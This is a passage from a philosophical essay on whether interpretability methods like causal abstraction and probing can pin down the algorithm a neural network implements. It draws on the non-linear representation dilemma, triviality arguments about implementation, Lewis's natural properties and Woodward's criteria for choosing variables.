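By the third layer, the smallest distance between inputs with the same equalities has shrunk by a factor of more than 250, compared with about 11 for inputs with different equalities. The identity of the first object is still encoded in principle, but a map would have to magnify tiny differences to use it. In shorter training runs, the identity algorithm achieved some alignment early on, especially in the third layer, but later lost it.

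The paper treats this result as a practical obstacle to finding a map whose existence the theorem guarantees. But the failed match could equally show that the test works properly, since the network has little use for the first object's identity once it has compared the pair. On this reading, the result is informative because the map's capacity was limited. An accidental limit isn't reliable, though. Reversible networks also matched M to random perceptrons quite well, and gave high scores to algorithms that the team had not trained the networks to use.

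### Experiments on language models

The larger experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their task was indirect object identification. For example, a text introduces Juana and Kristi, then stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, and the model should continue with "Juana". The task has only two possible outputs, the first token (a word or part of a word) of each name.

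The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate bit that records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. It answers with the second name introduced in an ABAB text, where A gives something to B, and with the first in an ABBA text. Replacing the bit with its value from a text with the other order should make the model switch names. The team intervened in the middle layer, with half of its dimensions reserved for the bit, and trained each map on a million interventions.

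Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But a reversible network matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size with random weights. It also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models run out of capacity late in training and that their activations bunch together in a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder to extract.

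The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task at around step 3,000 of its training. When the map was an eight-layer reversible network, the model matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including step 0. A four-layer map did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. The orthogonal map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model's did.

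These results partly depended on training the maps successfully. The team repeated the experiment with five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random start. One version never learned the task. Another did, but the team found no match for it even with the flexible map. They attribute this to poor training of the map, which is plausible. When they trained a map for the random 31-million-parameter model, the error showed no visible improvement for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly fell, so stopping too early would have led to the conclusion that no match existed.

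The results for random and failing models go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve their task. They are consistent with the argument that a network must answer correctly to implement an algorithm, because interchange intervention accuracy is an average over sampled pairs of inputs. These pairs almost always contain two different texts, so a map can score 100 per cent even if the model does badly without interventions. A perfect score in such an experiment is therefore not enough for abstraction as the theorem defines it. Sutter and colleagues compare the score with the model's ordinary accuracy, which at least shows when the model cannot do the task at all.

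### How far the theorem reaches

The most doubtful of the five assumptions is that no layer loses information. ReLU erases all differences between negative numbers, and a narrow layer may not have room for everything in a wider one. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks need not meet this condition. The argument also depends most on this assumption, because a network that has discarded information cannot match an algorithm that relies on it.

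The paper's second theorem says that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, almost surely loses no information in any layer if its weights are random. For two inputs to produce the same activations, some randomly chosen weight would have to equal one exact value, which has probability zero. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the total probability is still zero. The theorem covers transformers before training and treats activations as exact real numbers, which a computer can only approximate. It also applies to all the activations in a layer together. Sutter and colleagues only conjecture that the activations at a single position in the text are enough. The follow-up *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also cites later work and takes the transformers it studies to lose no information.

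The perceptron results suggest that even where the assumption holds, it may hold only weakly. Two sets of activations that differ by 0.0003 count as different in the proof, but the rest of the network, or a map of reasonable size, may not be able to use that difference.

The other assumptions are easier to accept for language models. A language model chooses among many tokens using far fewer dimensions, so it may never be able to rank some of them first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. Strictly speaking, the restriction to countable inputs excludes their own perceptron, which takes real-valued inputs, but any actual computer uses only finitely many values.

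A bigger limitation is that the theorem proves only that a map exists. The map in the toy example needed an entry for each of twelve mixed pairs. With n inputs and one variable there are n(n − 1) such pairs, or 999,000 for a thousand inputs. Building the map requires knowing all of the network's activations and the algorithm's answers, and Sutter and colleagues themselves describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not imply that training on a sample would find such a map, or that a map found this way would work on new inputs.

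The team measured the trained maps' accuracy on texts absent from the training set, so the maps did work on new inputs to some extent. But those texts reused names seen in training, and the map for the random model failed on entirely new names. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the theorem does. Flexible maps can fit some algorithms to networks that don't use them, and the fit can be good enough to pass a common kind of test.

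A network can meet the definition of implementation, though, even if no one could find the map. The definition therefore needs some constraint on which maps are allowed, but the theorem gives no reason to base that constraint on natural properties. The proof fails if we allow only linear maps, and limiting the map's size would also block the construction.

### The dilemma and the older dispute over probes

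Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, every algorithm fits the network. They can trade accuracy against simplicity between these extremes, though they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Experiments alone don't easily resolve this, because choosing a map already means assuming something about how networks store information. The language-model results seem to support using linear maps, since their accuracy followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. They advise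 deciding case by case. Researchers with independent reasons to expect linear storage may restrict themselves to linear maps, while others have to weigh accuracy against complexity.

Researchers had already had a similar dispute about probes, which are classifiers trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A simple probe can miss information that the network contains in a more complicated form. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the worry that a large probe may succeed because it has "learned the task" itself. The assumption that layers lose no information also comes up in this literature. If it holds, a powerful enough probe can recover anything that follows from the input, so we can learn little about the network from its success.

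To measure this problem, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does equally well on both may just be good at memorising. They found that the usual methods of preventing overfitting did not ensure selectivity. To get selective probes for parts of speech, they had to pass the activations through only ten dimensions.

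However, accuracy on a control task doesn't depend on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) assigned a random part of speech to each distinct word and found that accuracy fell substantially when random weights replaced the trained model's. The trained model's activations must therefore have helped with the random labels too, so low selectivity does not always mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews other proposals, such as measuring how short a description of the property becomes once the activations are known, or reporting accuracy for probes ranging from simple to complex. Both make the trade-off visible, but neither determines how complex a probe should be. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends selectivity as a check.

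A flexible alignment map can keep interventions from settling this dispute. Interventions change a network's activations instead of only reading them, but such a map can also determine which activations are put back. In the toy example, the translation into Y1 and Y2 acted as a very powerful probe, and the translation back supplied the answer.

Researchers can compare trained and random models, much as they would use a control task. On indirect object identification, the eight-layer map scores almost perfectly on both, so its success on the trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The orthogonal map does much better on the trained model, so it passes this check. But the check cannot show whether a network uses a variable that only a flexible map can find, because the eight-layer map would score almost perfectly on both models even if the trained one used such a variable.

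## The view that explanation needs objectively natural properties

Interventions alone cannot determine the right variables, such as whether to describe the equality circuit with B2 or D2. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, they also cannot determine which algorithm to attribute to a network if translations are unrestricted. Yet it seems wrong to say that a network that only copies its first input bit is comparing two bits. Anyone who thinks it is a fact that the network isn't comparing them, regardless of researchers' goals or convenience, needs something in the world besides the results of interventions to ground that fact. The best-known candidate is David Lewis's distinction between natural properties and all others.

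### Lewis's natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) counts any class of actual or possible things as a property. The property of being a donkey, for example, is the class of all actual and possible donkeys. Even miscellaneous classes count, so there are far more properties than any language could name. Any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or have nothing obvious in common. We therefore can't explain resemblance by saying that similar things share properties. Citing a thing's properties doesn't explain what it does either, because "almost all properties are causally irrelevant" and nothing distinguishes the relevant ones.

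Lewis's remedy is to single out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to causal powers. He took the idea from David Armstrong, who believed in universals, entities that are wholly present in each thing that has them. Armstrong accepted only the universals needed to account for resemblances and causal powers, so he did not accept a universal of being golden or wooden, being owned by Fred, or being grue. Lewis suspends judgement on whether universals exist, but insists that something has to account for what they were meant to explain. A philosopher could use universals to define the natural properties, or accept as a basic fact that some classes are natural and others are not.

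Naturalness also comes in degrees. Metallic things may not all share a single universal, but each has one from a group of closely related universals, and this makes being metallic fairly natural. *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?* (Hoffmann-Kolss 2023) describes a later version of the view, on which we define other properties from the perfectly natural ones using logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not". The more operations a property requires, the less natural it is.

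The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* suggests "arbitrary" as the opposite of "natural" in this sense, and Lewis's own word for the opposite is "gerrymandered". A variable in an artificial network could therefore be natural even though people built the network.

The toy network that copies its first bit shows how appealing to natural properties would help. The map that matched it to the wrong algorithm used a coordinate Y1, which equals 1 for four of the sixteen activation patterns that ordinary runs and interventions can reach. The first neuron's activation is 0 in one of these four patterns, −1 in another and 2 in the remaining two. The four patterns have nothing in common except that whoever built the map grouped them to get the right outputs. Someone who accepts natural properties can therefore call Y1 gerrymandered without saying the same of the first neuron's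 activation. A weighted sum of two activations would presumably be a little less natural than a single activation and far more natural than Y1. This would explain why a match found with a rotation seems more informative than one found with an unrestricted map.

### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

Philosophers of mind met the same difficulty decades before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. On a popular view, anything that carries out the right computation has a mind. Hilary Putnam objected in 1988 with a proof that every ordinary physical object carries out the computation of every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs. Such an automaton has a list of states and a rule for which state follows which.

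Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, illustrates the proof with a rock between 12:00 and 12:06 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it. Its total states at successive minutes are S0 to S6. The rock is in state a when it is in S0, S2, S4 or S6, and in state b when it is in S1, S3 or S5. It therefore passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. Grouping S0 to S6 differently would match the rock to a different automaton.

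John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar. He offered no construction and relied on the amount of activity in a wall. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms (Sprevak 2012, *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*), so some pattern among them might well have the program's structure.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, considers the reply that a and b are not real states of the rock, but sets it aside because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He objects instead that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A system that implements the automaton must go from A to B however it came to be in A, and must also be able to make the transitions that this run did not use. In slightly different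 surroundings, the rock might have gone from a into a state on neither list. Chalmers is in effect asking for correct behaviour under intervention, and nobody has shown that the rock or the wall provides it.

But he found that this requirement is easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can write the object's state as a pair of clock and dial positions. With the dial at 1, we match (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and so on to successive states of the automaton. If some of the automaton's states don't appear in this sequence, we match one of them to (1,2) and continue with the dial at 2. Every state now has the right successor, including those that the object never enters. Sprevak points out that a wristwatch inside the rock would be enough.

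Inputs make the task harder, since the mapping has to work for every sequence of inputs. But Chalmers shows that a system with a dial and a record of its past inputs implements every finite-state automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. In his example, one machine outputs zero whatever its input, and another checks whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add a dial and a recorder to the first machine, it implements the second.

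Theorem 1 is very similar. It assumes that no layer loses information about the input, which plays the same role as the recorder, and it also concludes that the right input-output behaviour is enough. In both cases the false implementation meets the counterfactual requirement because the system keeps enough information for someone to define the desired states after the fact.

### Separate parts

Chalmers's solution was to use computations whose states have several parts. Each state of his combinatorial-state automata is a list of substates, and a rule for each substate determines its next value from the current list. To implement such an automaton, a system must realise each substate in its own physical region and follow the rules whatever combination of substates it is in.

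False implementations can still pass, but only if every part keeps a complete record of all the parts. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after a hundred steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No realistic object could keep such records. Chalmers would like to exclude even imaginary objects large enough to do so, and suggests requiring that each transition result from a uniform causal mechanism rather than a long list of special cases. He leaves open how to define uniformity. A defender of natural properties could fairly reply that he now needs the distinction between natural and unnatural properties that he had set aside.

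The proof of Theorem 1 uses the giants' trick of redescribing a layer so that each coordinate identifies the complete pattern of activations. It needs no extra neurons, since it stores the pattern in the digits of a real number. It also breaks Chalmers's rule about separate regions, because each new coordinate depends on the whole layer. Chalmers says he needs the rule because, if an arbitrary global mapping can determine the value of each part, a system with no real parts meets the conditions as easily as one that has them.

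For neural networks, the rule would require each variable to have its own group of neurons, which excludes the distributed variables that a rotation can find. Chalmers suspects that the rule is too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves data from place to place. Sprevak adds that a device could carry several substates in the same place at different frequencies. He agrees with Chalmers that components should be independent, but thinks nobody has given an objective account of what makes them independent.

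Sprevak also argues that separate regions are not enough. He divides an object into neighbouring regions, applies Putnam's mapping to each, and treats the borders between them as inputs and outputs. This argument is less convincing because he does not show how to make the transitions hold in counterfactual cases too. He says this would not be hard, but Chalmers's calculation suggests that the regions would have to grow enormously.

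### A bucket of water as a vending machine

In 2009 Peter Godfrey-Smith presented a triviality argument that includes counterfactuals from the start. In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller explains it using a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. The machine has three internal states, for holding no money, 5 cents or 10 cents. It can give out nothing, a Coke, or a Coke with 5 cents in change.

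Godfrey-Smith replaces the machine's insides with a bucket of water. Each coin that falls in puts the water into a new state, and the ripples disturb the air above it in a way that depends on all the coins so far. A device at the surface sorts these disturbances into the three outputs. Sequences of up to three coins lead to fifteen states of the water, six of which count as "holding no money". The mapping covers every sequence, so it also gives the right outputs for coins that nobody inserted. Godfrey-Smith claims that a new outer layer of this kind could make any sufficiently complex system behave like an intelligent agent. In a summary in *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith writes that such arguments suggest that a functional description of a mind either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

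Godfrey-Smith extends the argument to systems with several parts. Chalmers requires every physical state that realises a value of one part to work correctly with every physical state that realises a value of another. Godfrey-Smith finds this too demanding, because an ageing brain might implement one computation throughout its life even if a part as it was in youth would not work with another part as it is in old age.

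The strict requirement seems right for neural networks, whatever we say about brains, because an interchange intervention can combine activations from any two runs and the network's weights do not change between them. On this standard, the bucket passes when an algorithm has only one internal variable, as the system with a recorder does. With several variables, gerrymandered realisers of an ordinary size fail if each variable needs its own region. The maps of Theorem 1 pass for any number of variables because they are not restricted in this way. Requiring correct behaviour under intervention therefore rules out the arguments about the rock and the wall, but not the argument from Theorem 1, which matters most for causal abstraction.

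Godfrey-Smith concludes that a theory of implementation has to limit which physical states we may group as one computational state. Naturalness would be such a limit. The conditions in which an ordinary vending machine holds no money are physically alike, while the six states of the water share only the fact that the sorting device treats them the same way. But functionalists wanted to describe minds independently of what they are made of, and Godfrey-Smith thinks they would have to give up some of that independence to accept this limit.

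Schiller hopes to do without any such standard of physical similarity. He proposes that two physical states realise the same computational state only if swapping them would not change how the system behaves. The bucket would fail this test, because a swap would change its ripples and someone would have to readjust the sorting device. Because the test resembles an interchange intervention, it does not exclude flexible alignment maps. In the toy network, Y1 = 1 and Y1 = 4 both stand for V = 1, and exchanging one for the other never changes the output. The map has already determined which activations count as the result of the exchange. Swapping can expose a false implementation only if something other than the map determines what counts as a swap.

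### Borrowing from causal powers

Hoffmann-Kolss argues that interventionism needs metaphysics even in everyday cases. Suppose an experimenter tests whether headaches cause a person's allergic rash by giving the person a painkiller and watching the rash. Woodward's conditions require that this intervention not be correlated with any other cause of the rash. The person is allergic to apples, so the painkiller shouldn't be given with apple juice.

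We can define a variable that is 1 if the person eats apples or does not take the painkiller, and 0 otherwise. This strange variable counts as a cause of the rash, because if someone who has taken the painkiller then eats an apple, its value changes from 0 to 1 and the rash appears. (Hoffmann-Kolss starts from a person who has taken no painkiller, for whom the value is already 1, but her argument still works with this correction.) Giving the painkiller is correlated with this variable by definition, so it is not a proper intervention after all. We can construct a similar variable for any other intervention on the headache. It follows that headaches cannot cause rashes, whatever the medical facts are.

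Ignoring correlations that hold only by definition would not solve the problem, because interventionists also hold other causes fixed while they intervene. If the strange variable starts at 1, keeping it at 1 while giving the painkiller means feeding the person an apple. The rash appears, so the headache counts as its cause even if the two are unrelated.

Hoffmann-Kolss thinks the obvious solution, banning disjunctive variables, would exclude too much. A variable is disjunctive if one of its values amounts to "this or that". Lewis and Rae Langton called a property disjunctive if it is less natural than any of the alternatives that make it up. The experimenter has good reason to track a disjunctive variable such as whether the person consumes apples or apple products, which covers juice, pie, red cabbage with apples and dishes nobody has invented yet.

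She looks instead at what the alternatives can do. On Sydney Shoemaker's theory, properties give their bearers causal powers that operate under certain conditions. All apple products share the power to cause a rash in someone with the allergy, whereas eating an apple and not taking a painkiller share no relevant power. Her rule requires an intervention to be independent of a disjunctive variable only if the alternatives share at least one power that bears on the effect. She does not claim that only causal powers could solve the problem, and Woodward has a related requirement that variables have unambiguous effects.

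This proposal suits neural networks better than a ranking by logical complexity, because it doesn't matter how many activation patterns realise a variable. In the hand-built equality network, all patterns with equal activations in the first pair of neurons share a power, because each leads the rest of the network to treat that pair as a match.

It is less clear whether the proposal excludes Y1. Each of the four patterns behind Y1 = 1 produces an output of 1 if and only if Y2 is 2 or 4. If this counts as a shared power, the proposal allows Y1, even though Y1 is gerrymandered. One could deny that it is a real power because Y2 is gerrymandered too, but that would again require sorting conditions into natural and unnatural ones. The proposal also assumes that we know which powers bear on the effect, which is much of what the experimenter is trying to find out.

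### Objections to naturalness

Every variable that an interpretability researcher might want appears to rank low on Lewis's scale. If the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, even a single activation corresponds to an enormous disjunction of electrical states in various kinds of chip. The equality of two activations ranks lower still. Sprevak notes that disjunctions are not bad in themselves, since an object's thermal energy also groups together countless arrangements of its particles.

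The best reply is that only comparisons of naturalness matter. True and spurious descriptions of the network both include the long physical definition of an activation, so they differ in naturalness only because of the steps from activations to variables. A rotation takes few steps, while the map in the proof takes a great many. But researchers can count these steps without believing in natural properties. Naturalness would add a reason to start from activations. Someone who started from Y1 and Y2 would find the neurons gerrymandered, just as people who start from grue and bleen find green contrived. The defender says that activations really are more natural. An opponent can say that activations come first because the network's weights act on them, which is a fact about this device and needs no general theory of properties.

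A more practical complaint is that nobody can measure naturalness. Counting logical operations requires a list of the perfectly natural properties, and Lewis gives no procedure for drawing one up. His defenders can answer that a distinction may be real even if we cannot measure it, and that similarity and simplicity are evidence of naturalness. This is a fair defence of the metaphysics, but someone choosing an alignment map would then rely entirely on similarity and simplicity, and would make the same choice if natural properties did not exist.

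It is also unclear why natural variables should explain better. Lewis links them to causal powers from the outset, so he can say that an explanation in unnatural terms leaves out what produced the effect. The link is plausible for mass or charge, but it is weaker for variables far from fundamental physics, where several fairly natural descriptions may exist. Shagrir, for example, describes an electronic gate that emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. The gate computes "and" if we count everything above 5 volts as a 1, but "or" if we count everything above 2.5 volts as a 1. Each description groups voltages into two unbroken ranges and correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the inputs, so naturalness gives us no reason to prefer either.

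It is also not settled whether Lewis's other theories need natural properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* lists laws, causation, events and mental content among the topics for which he relied on them. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) tries to rebuild several of his accounts, including those of causation and counterfactuals, without perfectly natural properties. If this can be done, the usefulness of natural properties elsewhere is no longer a strong reason to include them in a theory of explanation.

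Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, rejects the search for a constraint on implementation. He accepts that a bucket of water can implement any computation, but denies that this makes it a mind. The bucket shows no intelligent behaviour, so a theory of cognition has nothing to explain. He adds that electrical engineers have never felt threatened by the possibility of strange mappings. This works well for buckets and rocks, but a trained network does show the behaviour we want to explain, and Schweizer's approach would still leave us to choose among the algorithms that could produce it.

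## The view that interventionism can choose its own variables

If similarity and simplicity can serve every practical purpose of a theory of natural properties, an interventionist may prefer to leave out the metaphysics and choose the variables that are most useful for causal explanation. Woodward (2015) takes this approach in *The Problem of Variable Choice*. He assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends criteria for choosing them that fit a broadly interventionist account. These criteria favour variables that make it easy to find out what would happen under interventions.

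Woodward argues that this does not make causes depend on what researchers want. The goals he means are broad, such as explaining as opposed to merely predicting, and do not include personal preferences like some psychologists' insistence on behavioural variables. Once a goal is chosen, the system under study determines which variables achieve it. Someone who only wants to predict may choose other variables, but isn't making rival causal claims.

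### Woodward's criteria

Most of the criteria concern how variables relate to one another. This makes sense mathematically, because redescribing variables one at a time changes very little. If X and Y are statistically independent, so are any function of X and any function of Y. If the functions are one-to-one, dependent variables also stay dependent. A one-to-one redescription can therefore create or remove dependence only if it mixes variables, as the one from M to M* does.

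It should be possible to set each variable without setting the others. This rules out a model that treats LDL, HDL and total cholesterol as three separate variables, since nobody can change the total while holding both parts fixed. David Danks suggested a test for this in models where random noise affects each variable. If the noise on each variable is independent of the noise on the others, it acts like a separate intervention on each one.

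The values of a single variable should exclude one another. Suppose a switch sends a train down either the left or the right track, and both lead to the station. If one variable represents which track the train takes, the train's arrival doesn't depend on it. If "on the left track" and "on the right track" are two variables, under several theories of causation we hold the first fixed at "no", and the arrival then depends on the second. But setting both to "no" would mean the train took neither track. If that isn't a real possibility, the single variable is the better choice.

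A variable should also have unambiguous effects, which total cholesterol does not. Its relations to other variables should be stable, meaning that they hold when background conditions change. If a relation holds only in a narrow range of circumstances, researchers have more reason to worry that they have overfitted their data.

Woodward also prefers sparse models, in which each variable is connected to few others. If every variable is connected to every other, many causal graphs fit the same correlations, and we can't tell from the data which is right. He cites experiments by Lu and colleagues (2008) which suggest that ordinary people also expect causes to be few and strong. A related criterion is the causal Markov condition, which requires that a variable's direct causes account for its correlations with everything it does not affect. Spirtes's mixtures of two particle positions fail this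 condition because they are correlated and no cause accounts for the correlation.

Other things being equal, Woodward would choose variables that people can manipulate and measure. He points out that there is often a physical reason why we can manipulate one quantity and not another, which answers philosophers who may think this preference too centred on human beings. For example, the physics of gases explains why pressure stays steady long enough to measure and other quantities we might define do not. Finally, he considers it a defect in some cases if a set of variables cannot represent a real dependence.

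None of these criteria requires a variable to stand for a natural property in Lewis's sense. According to *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice*, Woodward sees variable choice as a scientific problem that goes beyond sorting natural kinds from gerrymandered predicates. We can judge whether a property is natural without knowing what else is in the model, but whether a variable has stable effects or few connections depends on the other variables. This dependence seems to be an advantage in the case of M and M*, where D2 looks no less natural than B2 and the difficulty comes from how the variables combine.

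However, the criteria can be difficult to apply. Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, argues that they do not suit social scientists well, since social scientists often have to use contested or loosely bounded concepts. *A model based approach* instead justifies many choices of variable by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. This account describes much of science accurately, but it offers little guidance for neural networks, where every activation is available.

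### Total cholesterol and well-defined interventions

Suppose a patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, for a total cholesterol of 180. A doctor could raise the total to 200 by raising LDL to 150, which would increase the risk of heart disease, or by raising HDL to 70, which would reduce it. Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no definite effect on the risk of heart disease.

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a clinical trial that uses diet to keep total cholesterol high in one group and medium in another. The medium group is 20 per cent less likely to develop heart disease. We can't interpret this difference as the effect of total cholesterol, even if the trial had no confounding and no random error, because another diet could produce the same totals with a different mix of LDL and HDL and lead to a different result. Using LDL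 and HDL as separate variables solves the problem. But total cholesterol might still be a good variable for studying another disease that depended only on the sum.

Researchers disagree about which interventions are well defined. The statistician Paul Holland accepted as causes only treatments, such as drugs and diets, that someone can define and apply independently of the person treated. He excluded attributes such as race and obesity because they can't be changed without changing other characteristics of the person. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made the related point that "the effect of obesity" is unclear, because people can lose weight in several ways, with different effects on how long they live. In a reply, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Judea Pearl treats manipulations as a convenient way to investigate causal relations that exist without them. On his view, a variable is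 a cause because other variables respond to it, as height responds to sex.

Dong proposes two conditions. The effect under study must be sufficiently determinate under conceivable interventions, and the available intervention must allow researchers to identify that effect. An imperfect intervention can meet the second condition, and the same intervention may be well defined for one effect but not for another. For example, intervening on sex might have a determinate total effect on someone's choice of college subject, but the direct effect, with social bias held fixed, may be impossible to identify from data in which that bias is always present.

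This helps researchers who already have candidate variables, but it gives them no way to find the first candidates. Dong acknowledges that the standard framework defines causal effects and ideal interventions relative to variables assumed to be suitable, and that it provides no procedure for checking that assumption. For example, we could discover that total cholesterol was ambiguous because we already knew about LDL and HDL.

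Causal abstraction already includes a version of this criterion. Raising LDL by 20 and raising HDL by 20 both correspond to raising the total by 20, so a model that contains only the total predicts the same outcome for both. The patient's risk differs between the two cases, so the equation that defines abstraction fails. This correctly excludes total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. However, the maps in Theorem 1 satisfy the equation by construction, so requiring unambiguous effects cannot exclude them.

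### How much detail a cause should contain

Even when we know what kind of thing to cite as a cause, we can describe it in more or less detail. Stephen Yablo's example is a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. Someone shows it a scarlet chip, and it pecks. Saying that the chip was red seems to explain this better than saying that it was scarlet.

Woodward accounts for such judgements with a principle of proportionality, which he stated in 2010. A good explanation gives accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and does not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to it. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, compares several variables we could use for the pigeon:

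| Values of the variable | How it fares |
|---|---|
| Scarlet, or any other colour | Wrongly implies that a crimson chip would not have made the pigeon peck |
| Every shade separately | Accurate, but separates shades that have the same effect |
| Scarlet, or cyan | Accurate, but gives no information about other colours |
| Red, or not red | Accurate, and covers every colour |
| Red chip or tickling or food, or none of these | Accurate, and covers everything that makes the pigeon peck |

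The last row assumes that tickling the pigeon or offering it food would also have made it peck. Almost nobody would prefer that explanation to "the chip was red". The Goldilocks problem is to say why we prefer explanations that are fairly abstract but not too abstract.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionists cannot use their own account to choose variables. On earlier versions of that account, the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, so a sufficiently detailed physical explanation would always beat one from psychology or economics. Woodward introduced proportionality partly to show that the more abstract explanation can be better.

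Taken literally, however, the principle does not favour "red or not red" over "scarlet or cyan", because every change in either variable changes whether the pigeon pecks. Franklin-Hall then considers requiring the cause variable to cover all the circumstances that could cause or prevent the effect. This excludes "scarlet or cyan", but it also makes the last row of the table better than "red or not red". Since almost any event could have come about in many ways, the best explanation would nearly always be that one of its possible causes occurred. She argues that balancing this requirement against stability also fails to recover the explanations scientists give.

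Franklin-Hall attributes the problem to interventionism's "excessive ecumenism" about variables. Woodward required variables only to have at least two possible values, not to be natural. She concludes that interventionists need more substantive constraints on variables, but adds that every causal theory of explanation faces some form of the problem.

Blanchard replies that she misunderstands what an explanation has to cover. It should describe how the effect depends on the factors it cites, but it need not cite every factor that could have produced the effect. He also thinks the last row fails by interventionism's own standards. If we learn only that the pigeon either saw red, was tickled or got food, we don't know whether to prevent the pecking by changing the chip, stopping the tickling or taking away the food.

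McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, concentrates on "scarlet or cyan". She requires a variable's values to cover every relevant possibility in the context, with no two values possible at once. This variable is not allowed for an ordinary paint chip, which could be olive green. Near a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, it would be allowed, and it would also be true that the pigeon would not have pecked if the chip had not been scarlet. McDonald adds that things that can occur together should have separate variables. This counts against the last row too, because someone could tickle the pigeon while showing it a red chip.

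These are good replies to the pigeon example, but both assume we already know what the separate factors are. Blanchard treats tickling, food and the chip's colour as three things we could change. McDonald assumes each variable represents properties of a single type, such as colour.

To see how much depends on this, we can leave food aside and replace "red" with a mixed variable. Let T be 1 if someone tickles the pigeon, and let X be 1 if either the chip is red or someone tickles the pigeon, but not both. The pigeon pecks if X or T is 1, just as it pecks if the chip is red or someone tickles it. The values of X and T together determine whether the chip is red and whether someone tickles the pigeon, and we can set either variable while holding the other fixed. In the original case, X is 1 and T is 0. Setting X to 0 while holding T at 0 means showing a chip that isn't red, so the pigeon doesn't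 peck. X therefore seems to identify an intervention as precisely as "red" does. McDonald could object that X mixes colour with touch, but she would need some account of which properties belong to the same type. Proportionality can help us choose the level of detail once we have the factors, but these replies don't show that we can use it to choose the factors.

Woodward has also weakened the principle. Elliott Sober and Lawrence Shapiro gave an example in which Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. "Because X was 3" seems no worse an explanation than "because X was 3 or 22". Blanchard reports that Woodward later dropped the condition against distinctions that make no difference. The revised version allows "red or not red" but gives no deep reason to prefer it to a complete list of shades. This avoids the counterexample but gives up some of the original argument that more abstract explanations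 are better.

*Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* raises the question of whether the theory in Woodward's later book ever recommends leaving out differences that affect the outcome only slightly. Interpretability researchers often leave out such differences when they accept an algorithm that predicts the results of most but not all interchange interventions.

### Applying the criteria to neural networks

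An early attempt to apply interventionism to neural networks concerned attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a network draws on each word of a text. Researchers had been using these weights to explain a network's decisions, assuming that words with large weights mattered most. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that they could sometimes scramble the weights without making the network perform worse. Serrano and Smith found that they could sometimes set more than 90 per cent of them to zero without affecting performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so changing the weights alone exaggerates how arbitrary they are.

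In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) assessed this dispute using Woodward's account, which requires an intervention to be surgical, meaning that it changes the intended cause without affecting the outcome by another route. They argue that nobody can manipulate attention weights in this way, and conclude that attention layers cannot provide causal explanations of how networks process text. Single weights are hard to change surgically because the weights a network uses together normally add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. But an experimenter can replace the whole set in one step and leave the rest of the network to respond, which seems surgical enough. If the output then stays the same, that is also causal information. The evidence shows that individual attention weights are often poor variables for explaining the output, but the claim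 that causal explanation is impossible goes too far.

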